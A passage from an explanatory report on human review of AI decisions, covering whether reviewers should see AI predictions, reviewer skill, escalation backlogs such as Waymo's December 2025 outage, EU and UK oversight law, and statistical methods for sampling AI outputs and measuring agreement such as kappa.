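| That the model had deferred to a person | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Participants did best when they knew the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. The researchers suggest that people expected deferred pictures to be difficult and concentrated harder, though they did not measure time or attention.

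Seeing the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on pictures the model got right, but lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures the model got wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Participants were swayed about as easily by right predictions as by wrong ones, but more of their answers differed from the wrong ones to begin with. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants gave a different answer about 30% of the time when the model was right and 55% of the time when it was wrong. In both cases, showing the prediction changed about one in six of the answers that would otherwise have differed from it. Participants who were unsure of their own answer followed the model more than those who were confident.

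Whether to show the AI's answer therefore depends on how often the AI is right about escalated cases. Let $q$ be that share, $g$ the gain in accuracy from seeing a right answer and $l$ the loss from seeing a wrong one. Showing the answer helps if $q\,g > (1-q)\,l$, or

$$q > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

If a correct prediction raises reviewers' accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowers it by 8.7, the AI has to be right on at least 63% of the cases for showing its predictions to be worthwhile. The wildlife model was right on 58% of the pictures it escalated, so hiding its prediction was the better choice. The insurer's system is right on 70% of escalated claims, so showing its answers would raise reviewers' accuracy by about one point if the same gain and loss applied. Showing an AI's answers can therefore help on ordinary cases, where the AI is nearly always right, but lower accuracy on escalated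 ones.

The wildlife experiment may exaggerate the harm. Participants practised on ten examples, nine of which had correct predictions, so they had reason to expect a much better model than they got. But reviewers at work can easily be in the same position. If the insurer tells them that its system is right 91.6% of the time, which is its accuracy across all claims, they will trust it too much on the claims they receive. They need to know that it is wrong on three in ten of those.

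Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results will hold for other tasks. Two experts on the Serengeti pictures took the same test. Both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but the effect of its predictions was less consistent.

A first reviewer's decision can bias a second reviewer who sees it, just as an AI's answer can, so both may need to be hidden. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to judge how similar pairs of faces were. A label showing an earlier decision about the pair influenced the volunteers' judgements equally whether it credited a computer or a person.

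One reason to show reviewers the AI's answer is that AI advice often helps. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three face-matching experiments in which AI advice generally made people more accurate. However, people often accepted the AI's mistakes, and even with its help they did no better than the AI alone. If the same is true of a company's escalated cases, the reviewers add cost without preventing errors.

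Advice may be most useful when people are looking for something rare. Nearly everyone at a passport desk matches their photograph, and people who seldom see a mismatch tend to overlook one. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that face-recognition software helped people with these rare mismatches, though it could also bias them. The insurer's escalation queue is different because wrong answers are common there.

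Explanations do not reliably protect reviewers from bad advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. The clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

The same report describes a 2025 experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers with these priorities might catch an AI's costly mistakes but let its discriminatory ones through.

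An organisation can also tell reviewers why a case was escalated without showing them the AI's answer. If a guardrail flags an invoice for possible hidden text, the reviewer needs to know that, but not that the system would have paid the claim. For claims with low scores, the insurer could hide the system's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own, then show it and allow a change. This would take more time, but the first answers would be independent of the system's, and the insurer could see whether the changes were improvements.

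### How much do reviewers differ?

An average for all reviewers can hide large differences between them. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements of how alike two faces look with those of face-recognition algorithms. Nearly 4,000 people also took a standard test of face-recognition ability. People who were better at recognising faces matched the algorithms' judgements at least 15% more often, depending on the algorithm, according to *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, an article from the Lucy Family Institute, a research centre that one of the researchers directs.

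The six algorithms also differed from one another. For some, agreement with people depended on whether the faces were Black or white, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), a news article from Dobolyi's university. Dobolyi argues in the article that an average person may be no better than a given model and that organisations should measure how good their reviewers are.

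The study is good evidence that people differ in ability, but none of its participants had to check a match proposed by an algorithm. Agreement with an algorithm is a poor measure of the ability to catch its errors, because people who judge faces much as the algorithm does may be right about most pairs and still be fooled by the same look-alikes. To measure how well its reviewers catch errors, an organisation would have to test them on matches that the algorithm got wrong.

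Differences between reviewers matter because reviewers are, on average, only slightly more accurate than the system on escalated cases. The insurer's system is right on 70% of these cases. If the reviewers average 78% but range from 65% to 90%, the weakest are less accurate than the system, and a customer's outcome depends partly on which reviewer gets the claim. The insurer could send hard claims to its best reviewers, but it needs many test claims to identify them. If a reviewer gets 78% of 100 test claims right, the margin of error is about eight points, so the reviewer's true accuracy could be as low as the system's. With 400 claims, the margin is about four points.

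### What happens when many cases arrive at once?

Even an accurate reviewer is of little use if the decision comes too late. Queues form well before the average number of arrivals reaches the number of cases that people can handle, because both arrivals and review times vary. Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per case on average. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive independently and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is

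$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times 5 \text{ minutes},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. The wait is 5 minutes at 50%, 20 minutes at 80%, 45 minutes at 90% and 95 minutes at 95%. An organisation that keeps its reviewers almost fully occupied will therefore make customers wait even if its forecast of the average workload is correct.

A large team can normally keep up more easily, because random variations in the number of escalated cases partly cancel out. Suppose a bank's fraud system checks 1,000 card payments a minute and escalates 2% of them, or 20 a minute, to a team that can decide 40 a minute. If doubt about one payment is unrelated to doubt about another, the number escalated each minute will usually be between about 11 and 29, and will almost never exceed 40.

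Now suppose tickets for a popular concert go on sale through a seller the system has not seen before. For half an hour, it marks 10% of payments as doubtful and escalates 100 a minute. The backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,800, so the last customer in the queue waits 45 minutes. When escalations return to 20 a minute, the team needs another 90 minutes to clear the backlog. Over the day, however, the bank escalates an average of only about 22 payments a minute, so a daily report would show that the team was busy little more than half the time.

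A real surge of this kind occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's self-driving taxis stopped at or in the middle of junctions, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for a confirmation check before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog, and some delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park.

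Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Each request may have been sensible by itself, but one event led many cars to request checks at the same time, so the number of requests on an ordinary day was a poor guide to the staff needed. The account does not give the number of requests, the size of the remote team or the length of the delays, so readers cannot work out how many more people would have been enough.

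Waiting was also unusually disruptive, because a car that stops for an answer can block the road, whereas a delayed insurance claim does not delay the next one. An organisation that escalates urgent cases needs a safe default for those that get no answer in time, such as holding a payment or finding somewhere to park the car.

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests when they are most likely to pile up. It is a good change if staff had nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, but Waymo does not report how often they did. If they had often stopped the car from making a mistake, the change is risky.

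Saketos and colleagues propose lowering the threshold as the queue grows, which carries a similar risk. The rule relies on the scores staying accurate, but a surge often starts because something unfamiliar has happened, which is also when the scores are least reliable. Sometimes a person can instead investigate the cause that the cases share. Once someone at the bank has confirmed that the ticket seller is genuine, the system can approve most of the waiting payments without 1,800 separate reviews.

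### What do the law and regulators expect?

The EU's AI Act depends on people being able to oversee high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, lending and marking students' work. Under *Article 14*, published on the European Commission's website, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

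Knowing that a model can err may do little to stop people from following its wrong predictions. Bondi and colleagues' participants had seen the model make a mistake during training, but its wrong predictions still swayed them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require reviewers to reach any particular accuracy. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues more generally that EU law falls short on the quality of human oversight.

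Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. If each person would miss a false match 30% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 9% of the time. If the same look-alike fools both, or both see the system's answer first, the figure could be close to 30%.

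None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The duties for the listed uses were originally due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the dates, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

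Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, explains that "solely" means without meaningful human intervention. If the insurer's refusal of a large claim counts as a significant effect, the system can issue that refusal by itself only under one of the exceptions. Sending the claim to a reviewer takes the decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer really considers the claim, rather than approving whatever the system suggests.

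The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22 in a separate package of changes to digital law. A draft compromise among member states dropped that proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

The UK has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, replaced a general ban on such decisions with permission subject to safeguards. The safeguards apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so that involvement still matters legally. In an assessment of its draft guidance on the new rules, the ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, noted evidence that organisations implement it inconsistently.

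The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI systems, is more practical than the legislation. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, adequate training, and enough independence to challenge decisions. It also expects organisations to log each override with the reason, and to set a target accuracy and a sampling method for testing the system. The guidance also suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that they use their own judgement.

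In its 2025 report, the EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. One is that automated systems will hand unusual cases to a person. Another is that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Kokje and colleagues' face-matching results also contradict that assumption. The EDPS also warns against assuming that reviewers have the authority, time and motivation to disagree with the system.

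Two of its examples show how management can make a formal review process ineffective. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without properly reviewing them, partly because their targets rewarded volume. A better confidence score or screen layout would not have solved either problem.

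EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, turns these warnings into measures that an organisation can check, including a maximum workload per shift, periodic tests of how reviewers decide without the system's help, and records of how often reviewers disagree with each other. The checklist also recommends showing confidence scores with the system's outputs. Showing the scores may help someone who supervises all of a system's decisions, but Bondi and colleagues' results are a reason to test this practice before using it for escalated cases.

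The checklist also warns that a system should not go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. This warning makes more sense if it applies only to systems that would release bad decisions unless people stepped in. A strict reading could also rule out the insurer's system, which sends 20% of claims to people, but a system that reliably passes on the claims it cannot judge is working as intended. The insurer can use this defence only if its reviewers decide those claims better than the system would.

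The EDPS also recommends planting anomalies among real cases and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. The organisation knows the right answers to the planted cases, so it can measure how many errors reviewers catch, which it cannot learn from the number of answers they overturn. If the planted errors are easier to spot than those in real escalated cases, the test will overstate reviewers' accuracy, as a test on ordinary claims would.

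## How should outputs be sampled for a second, human assessment?

An organisation can use planted anomalies to measure how well reviewers catch errors, but not how often the system makes them. To estimate that, it needs assessors to judge a random sample of real cases. Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI system to label 100,000 new listings a month as allowed or forbidden. The system releases 90,000 of its labels and escalates the other 10,000 listings to reviewers.

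### From the population to the final comparison

The marketplace first defines the population, the full set of outputs that the estimate should describe. Here it is every listing the system labelled that month, including those a reviewer later decided. The system has to store its own label even for escalated listings, so that the marketplace can compare it with an assessor's.

The population also depends on what counts as one case. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) used three language models and a simpler rule-based program to look for private grants to US universities with a stated research purpose. The 799,675 grant records shared only 121,070 different descriptions, and the description "Education" alone covered 45,082 records worth $13.9 billion. A mistake about that description would count as one error if each description were a case, but as 45,082 errors if each grant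 were.

Next, a computer draws the sample at random, so every listing has a known chance of selection. An assessor who finds a listing too hard to judge should record that instead of swapping it for another, or the sample will gradually lose its hardest cases.

The assessor should not see the system's label. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted them. When the researchers scored the language model against labels people had made with its help, its measured performance rose significantly. The themes were open to interpretation, so the effect may be smaller where the right answer is clearer.

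The marketplace then compares the two labels and calculates the agreement rate. The next section covers other measures, such as kappa. Some disagreements will be the assessor's mistakes, so another person, the adjudicator, often settles them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, annotators saw the model's answers only after giving their own, and an expert then settled the disagreements. In several cases the model's answer reflected something the annotators had missed, such as a remark suggesting the speaker was vegetarian.

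Adjudicating only the disagreements overstates the system's accuracy, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* explains. Suppose the system and the assessor each get 100 of 1,000 listings wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. They disagree on 100 listings, and a perfect adjudicator finds that the system was wrong on 50 of them. The system appears to be 95% accurate instead of 90%, because nobody rechecked the 50 listings that both got wrong. The adjudicator can correct for this by also checking a random tenth of the 900 agreements. This should find about five shared errors, each representing ten among all the agreements.

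Koomullil avoided the problem by having three people independently read each of 651 sampled descriptions and then discuss the 152 on which they had split, regardless of whether they disagreed with the AI. The choice of reader affected the estimates more than sampling error did. Estimated research grants came to $10.1 billion with one reader's labels, $14.0 billion with another's, and $13.5 billion with the adjudicated labels, while the margin of sampling error on the adjudicated figure was about $0.7 billion.

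### Why escalated cases alone give the wrong rate

The marketplace might consider using its reviewers' existing decisions, which cover 10,000 listings a month, instead of a random sample. If it hides the system's labels from the reviewers, their decisions can be used as blind assessments.

| | Listings | Agreement with people | Listings a person judges | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 10,000 | 70% | 10,000 | 1 |
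| Released | 90,000 | 96% | 900 | 100 |

People would agree with the system on 7,000 of the 10,000 escalated listings and 86,400 of the 90,000 released ones, so the true agreement rate is 93.4%. Checking only the escalated listings would give 70%. If the marketplace also checked 900 random released listings and simply pooled the results, the estimate would rise only to about 72% (7,864 agreements out of 10,900).

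The remedy is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If $a_i$ is 1 when the person and the system agree on case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the case's chance of selection, the estimate is

$$\hat A = \frac{\sum_i a_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}.$$

Each released listing in the sample had a 1% chance of selection, so it stands for 100 listings. The estimate becomes (7,000 + 86,400)/100,000, or 93.4%.

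Trends in agreement among escalated cases can also mislead. Suppose the marketplace raises its threshold and escalates another 10,000 listings, on which the system agrees with people 90% of the time. Agreement among escalated listings rises from 70% to 80%, even though the system has not changed.

The opposite shortcut, assuming that confident outputs are right and sampling only the rest, can produce misleading estimates. Koomullil tested it by repeatedly drawing samples from descriptions that people had already labelled. One rule accepted AI labels covering 98% of the money, and those labels were wrong on only 2.6% of it. But the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true total at most 8% of the time, because they didn't account for errors among the accepted labels. Released outputs therefore need their own random sample, however accurate they seem.

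### How many cases are enough?

For a simple random sample, the number of cases needed to estimate an agreement rate $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

If agreement is about 95% and the marketplace wants a margin of error of one percentage point, it needs about 1,825 cases. A margin of two points needs only 457, and a margin of half a point needs about 7,300, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Adjusting for the marketplace's 100,000 listings only reduces 1,825 to about 1,790. The home insurer's 500 blind assessments, with agreement near 92%, give a margin of about 2.4 points.

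The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when the sample contains few errors. If assessors find no errors in 300 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases. The exact binomial bound that the online shop used to choose its threshold is safer.

If a random sample of $n$ cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. This shortcut is called the rule of three. With 300 error-free cases, the limit is 1%, because a system that errs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 cases. For the marketplace, a 1% error rate would mean 900 wrong labels released a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

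An organisation should therefore decide which error rate it needs to detect before it decides how many cases to assess. Prove AI, a company that sells tools for checking AI systems, argues that departments processing invoices usually start with how many invoices their staff have time to check, and often have no written figure for the error rate they are willing to miss.

### Quotas for small groups and costly errors

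A sample can be large enough to estimate the overall average but far too small to estimate the average for a group within it. If 2% of the marketplace's listings are in Swahili, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the population into groups, or strata, and drawing a set number of cases from each.

Suppose the marketplace assesses 100 Swahili listings and 400 others, and finds agreement of 80% for Swahili and 94% for the rest. The margin of error for Swahili is about eight points, compared with roughly 25 for a sample of ten. The overall estimate must still use weights, because Swahili makes up a fifth of the sample but only a fiftieth of the population. The weighted rate is 93.7%, while pooling the 500 listings without weights gives 91.2%. The quota raises the margin on the overall rate only slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3 points.

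If only the overall rate matters, the most precise plan gives each stratum a share of the sample proportional to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

where $N_h$ is the number of cases in the stratum and $p_h$ is its agreement rate. With 1,000 assessments to divide between escalated and released listings, the marketplace would take about 206 escalated ones, twice their share of the population. But the margin would be 1.4 points instead of the 1.5 from a simple random sample. The main reason for quotas is to learn about the groups themselves.

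Another reason to sample some categories more heavily is that their errors are more serious. Wrongly allowing a dangerous medicine matters more than wrongly blocking a lamp, yet medicines might make up only 1% of listings, so a random sample of 500 would include about five. If the marketplace instead assesses a sample of 300 medicine listings and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that the system is wrong on no more than about 1% of medicine listings.

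When an error costs money, the chance of selection can depend on the amount. Koomullil divided descriptions into strata by how the AI models had voted, then sampled within each stratum in proportion to the money each description covered. This gave precise estimates of dollars but poor estimates of the number of descriptions, because those covering little money had tiny chances of selection and therefore huge weights. With this sample, a rule for accepting AI labels while limiting the share of wrongly labelled descriptions could not accept any. An organisation that cares about both money and the number of customers affected needs to plan its sample for both.

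Rare errors are difficult to measure even when they are all equally serious. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) studied a model that was wrong on 0.44% of cases, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two errors. They compared random sampling with stratified sampling, importance sampling and a combination of the two. Stratified sampling grouped cases by the model's prediction and version. Importance sampling gave a higher chance of selection to cases whose scores indicated a likely error, then weighted each selected case by the inverse of its chance of selection.

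| Method, with 500 human labels | Efficiency relative to random sampling |
|---|---|
| Stratified | 2.6 |
| Importance | 4.2 |
| Combined | 6.3 |

An efficiency of 6.3 means that 500 labels gave an estimate about as precise as 3,150 random ones would. The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling (0.92) because its score predicted the errors poorly. The combined method reached 1.65. With 2,500 labels on the model with rare errors, importance sampling alone did about as well as the combined method.

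### Can AI labels stretch a small human sample?

The marketplace could cheaply have another language model judge every listing, but treating its answers as people's would be unreliable. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbots people had preferred in about 55,000 comparisons and was right 68% of the time.

Prediction-powered inference uses the AI judge's labels without trusting them. The AI judge assesses all the listings, people assess a random sample, and the sample shows how far the AI judge's labels are off. One version of the estimate is

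$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}}).$$

$\bar Y$ is the rate at which people agree with the system in the sample. The two $\bar f$ terms are the rates at which the AI judge agrees with the system, the first on all the listings and the second on the sampled ones. $\lambda$ controls how much weight the AI judge gets.

Suppose people agree with the system on 93% of 500 sampled listings, while the AI judge agrees with the system on 96% of those and 97% of all listings. The sample was apparently slightly harder than average, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate rises from 93% to 94%. The AI judge is too lenient, but its leniency cancels out because it raises both the 96% and the 97%.

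In Koomullil's results, eight ways of combining the AI models' answers gave research totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After this correction with the human sample, the eight estimates were within $0.4 billion of each other.

The number of human labels this saves depends on $R^2$, the squared correlation between the AI judge's labels and people's. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that if there are many more AI labels than human ones, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about $R^2$, so an $R^2$ of 0.5 roughly halves it.

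When errors are rare, an AI judge can be very accurate and still have a low $R^2$. Suppose the marketplace's system is wrong on 5% of listings, and the AI judge catches 80% of those errors but also wrongly flags 5% of correct labels. The AI judge is right 94% of the time, but the formulas from Chen and colleagues give an $R^2$ of 0.33, which reduces the number of assessments needed from 1,825 to about 1,210. If the AI judge wrongly flagged only 1% of correct labels, $R^2$ would be 0.63 and about 675 assessments would be enough.

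The choice of $\lambda$ also matters. In the example with an $R^2$ of 0.33, the best value is about 0.45. With $\lambda = 1$, the marketplace would need about 2,150 assessments, more than if it ignored the AI judge.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many AI ratings are worth collecting. If the AI judge's $R^2$ is 0.70, then 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings are as informative as 200 human ratings. Matching those 200 always takes at least 60 human ratings, which is 200 × (1 − 0.70), however many AI ratings are added. Kim also considers collecting more of the human ratings on the kinds of case where the AI judge predicts human ratings poorly. This reduced the number of human ratings needed by at most about 13%, and by barely 2% when the AI judge's $R^2$ was 0.6 on one kind of case and 0.3 on the other.

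These plans need an estimate of $R^2$ from a pilot study, and if the pilot overstates it, the sample will be too small. AI predictions can also help less if the sampling plan already uses the AI's answers. Koomullil's strata were based on the AI models' votes, so adding the best combination of AI predictions narrowed the confidence interval by only 3%. With a simple random sample, the same predictions would have cut the variance to a seventh.

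### Choosing uncertain cases without losing the average

Active sampling gives human assessors more of the cases that the AI is likely to get wrong. Unlike escalation, it gives every case a known, non-zero chance of selection. By contrast, the "low confidence sampling" that *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes takes only the cases with the lowest confidence. Confident cases then have no chance of selection, so weighting cannot make the sample represent them.

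Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give the best rule for estimating an average. If $f(x)$ is the AI's prediction for case $x$ and $Y$ is the human answer, the chance of selection should be

$$\pi(x) \propto \sqrt{E[(Y-f(x))^2 \mid x]}.$$

An output's chance of being sampled for human assessment should be proportional to the typical size of the AI's error on such cases. Nobody knows that size in advance, so organisations use a measure of the AI's uncertainty instead.

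If the AI's scores are overconfident, sampling by confidence can give a worse estimate of the error rate than random sampling. Suppose the marketplace assesses one in ten doubtful listings but only one in 1,000 confident ones. A single confident error in the sample then represents 1,000 listings and adds a percentage point to the estimated error rate. Another sample from the same month might contain no such error and give a much lower rate. In Lail's dice experiment, selecting the items with the lowest stated confidence worked no better than selecting at random.

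Li and colleagues propose mixing the two approaches:

$$\pi^{(\rho)} \propto \pi^{1-\rho}\,\pi_{\text{unif}}^{\rho}.$$

The mixture is pure active sampling when $\rho = 0$ and gives every case the same chance of selection when $\rho = 1$. The method uses early human labels to estimate how well uncertainty predicts error, and moves towards equal chances if there is little evidence that it does. In tests with GPT-4o's labels of political bias, politeness and misinformation, pure active sampling often gave wide intervals, while the mixture was almost never worse than random sampling.

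Koomullil found a similar contrast when drawing 100 descriptions. Active sampling with a well-calibrated predictor had a typical error 42% lower than that of sampling in proportion to money. With an overconfident predictor, it was 82% higher, at $2.39 billion instead of $1.31 billion. Mixing the two methods equally reduced the error to $1.41 billion. An organisation that has not checked its scores should therefore begin with a plain random sample, which it can also use to calibrate them.

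### How often should an organisation sample?

A single sample describes only the period it came from. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends scheduled reviews, such as weekly or monthly, and extra reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance or system updates. *Statement 38* of the Australian government's AI standard requires agencies to test systems periodically after deployment and to monitor performance and drift against measures they defined beforehand.

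Sampling more often reveals a sudden failure sooner, but each sample is smaller and so varies more by chance. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps to separate real changes from chance. It plots the disagreement rate for each period against an upper limit, usually

$$\bar p + 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the normal disagreement rate and $n$ is the number of cases per period. If the marketplace normally has 6.6% disagreement and assesses 200 random listings a week, the limit is 11.9%, so 24 disagreements in a week raise an alarm.

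The chart would raise a false alarm about once in five years. If the disagreement rate doubled, the chart would have about a 73% chance of detecting the change in the first week. A rise to 9% would take about 11 weeks to detect on average, so the marketplace should also look at several weeks together. A stricter limit would catch small changes sooner but cause more false alarms. If chance alone crossed the limit in 2.5% of weeks, the marketplace would have a 73% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year.

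In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few human labels with many AI labels in each period. Their method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since launch exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. It limits the overall chance of a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. In their experiments, it detected harmful changes sooner than methods that used only human labels.

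Averaging since launch is slow to reveal a change, though. If disagreement stays at 6.6% for 40 weeks and then doubles, the average takes 18 more weeks to rise by two points, even if disagreement is measured without error. A moving window of recent cases, like the one in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, responds faster. The marketplace could also restart the average after each model update, although each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

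After a model update, the marketplace can run the new model on listings that assessors have already judged. Suppose each model agrees with people on about 93% of 500 listings, and on 4% of the listings only one of the two models agrees with people. The margin of error on the difference between the models is then about 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 if each model had its own sample of 500. If there are more than two possible answers, assessors must have recorded their own answers, because knowing that the old model was wrong doesn't show whether the new model's different answer is right. The marketplace still needs a fresh sample, because the old listings may not include the kinds that are arriving now.

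### When many errors share one cause

An AI system that misreads one document often misreads every document like it, whereas people's mistakes tend to be scattered. Prove AI gives the example of a firm that samples 200 of its 40,000 invoices and finds three errors. The estimated error rate is 1.5%, but if all three invoices use the same supplier's layout, the system may be wrong on nearly every invoice with that layout and almost none of the others.

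If the firm drew its 200 invoices individually at random from the whole quarter, 1.5% is an unbiased estimate of that quarter's error rate and the usual margin of error applies, even if the errors are not independent. Prove AI suggests that projecting a rate from a sample is sound only when errors are roughly independent, which is too strong. It would be wrong, though, to assume that every supplier has a 1.5% error rate.

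Clustering does reduce precision if the sample itself comes in groups. Suppose the marketplace picks 20 sellers at random and assesses 25 listings from each. Listings from the same seller resemble each other, so these 500 contain less information than 500 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect:

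$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(B-1).$$

Here $B$ is the number of cases in each group, and $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), groups of 25 with a $\rho$ of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. The marketplace's 500 listings would then give about as much information as 147 independent ones.

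Assessors can create groups too, because one may be stricter than another. If five assessors judge 100 listings each, and differences between them account for just 1% of the variance, the design effect is about 2. Having more assessors judge fewer cases each reduces the design effect.

When errors share a cause, the greater danger is that a small sample can miss them all. Suppose the system mislabels all 200 listings that use one seller's template, and these make up 0.2% of all listings. A random sample of 500 has a 37% chance of including none of them. By the rule of three, the marketplace would need to sample about 1,500 listings to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A later section describes a scoring fault in Massachusetts that affected only a small share of essays.

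The marketplace would find this fault with far fewer assessments if it checked a few listings from each common template, or if it followed up each error in the random sample by checking other listings with the same seller, template or product type. It should leave the follow-up listings out of the agreement rate, because it chose them for their likely errors and doesn't know how likely each was to be selected.

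## How is agreement between system and assessor measured, and what does it show?

The online marketplace now has two labels for every sampled listing, one from the system and one from an assessor. The agreement rate, also called percent agreement, is the share of sampled listings on which the two labels match. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much agreement would be expected by chance, or which label was right when they differed.

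### Kappa and related measures

Suppose the marketplace samples 1,000 listings that users have reported. The system and the assessor each forbid half of them, and their labels match on 940. Two people who forbade half the listings by tossing coins would match on about 500. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two labelled independently but kept their own rates of forbidding. For the reported listings, kappa is (0.94 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

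Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which is wasteful when the answers lie on a scale. Suppose the system also rates the quality of each listing's photographs from 1 to 4. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of listings that the system rates $i$ and the assessor rates $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. If each uses all four ratings equally often and they disagree on 20% of listings, plain kappa is 0.73 regardless of the size of the disagreements. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.92 if every disagreement is by one point and 0.28 if every disagreement is by three.

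The same disagreements give a higher quadratic weighted kappa on a longer scale, so a high value can go with exact agreement on only half the cases. If the system matches the assessor on half the listings and is one point away on the rest, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.80 on the four-point scale and 0.97 on a ten-point one, again with all ratings equally common.

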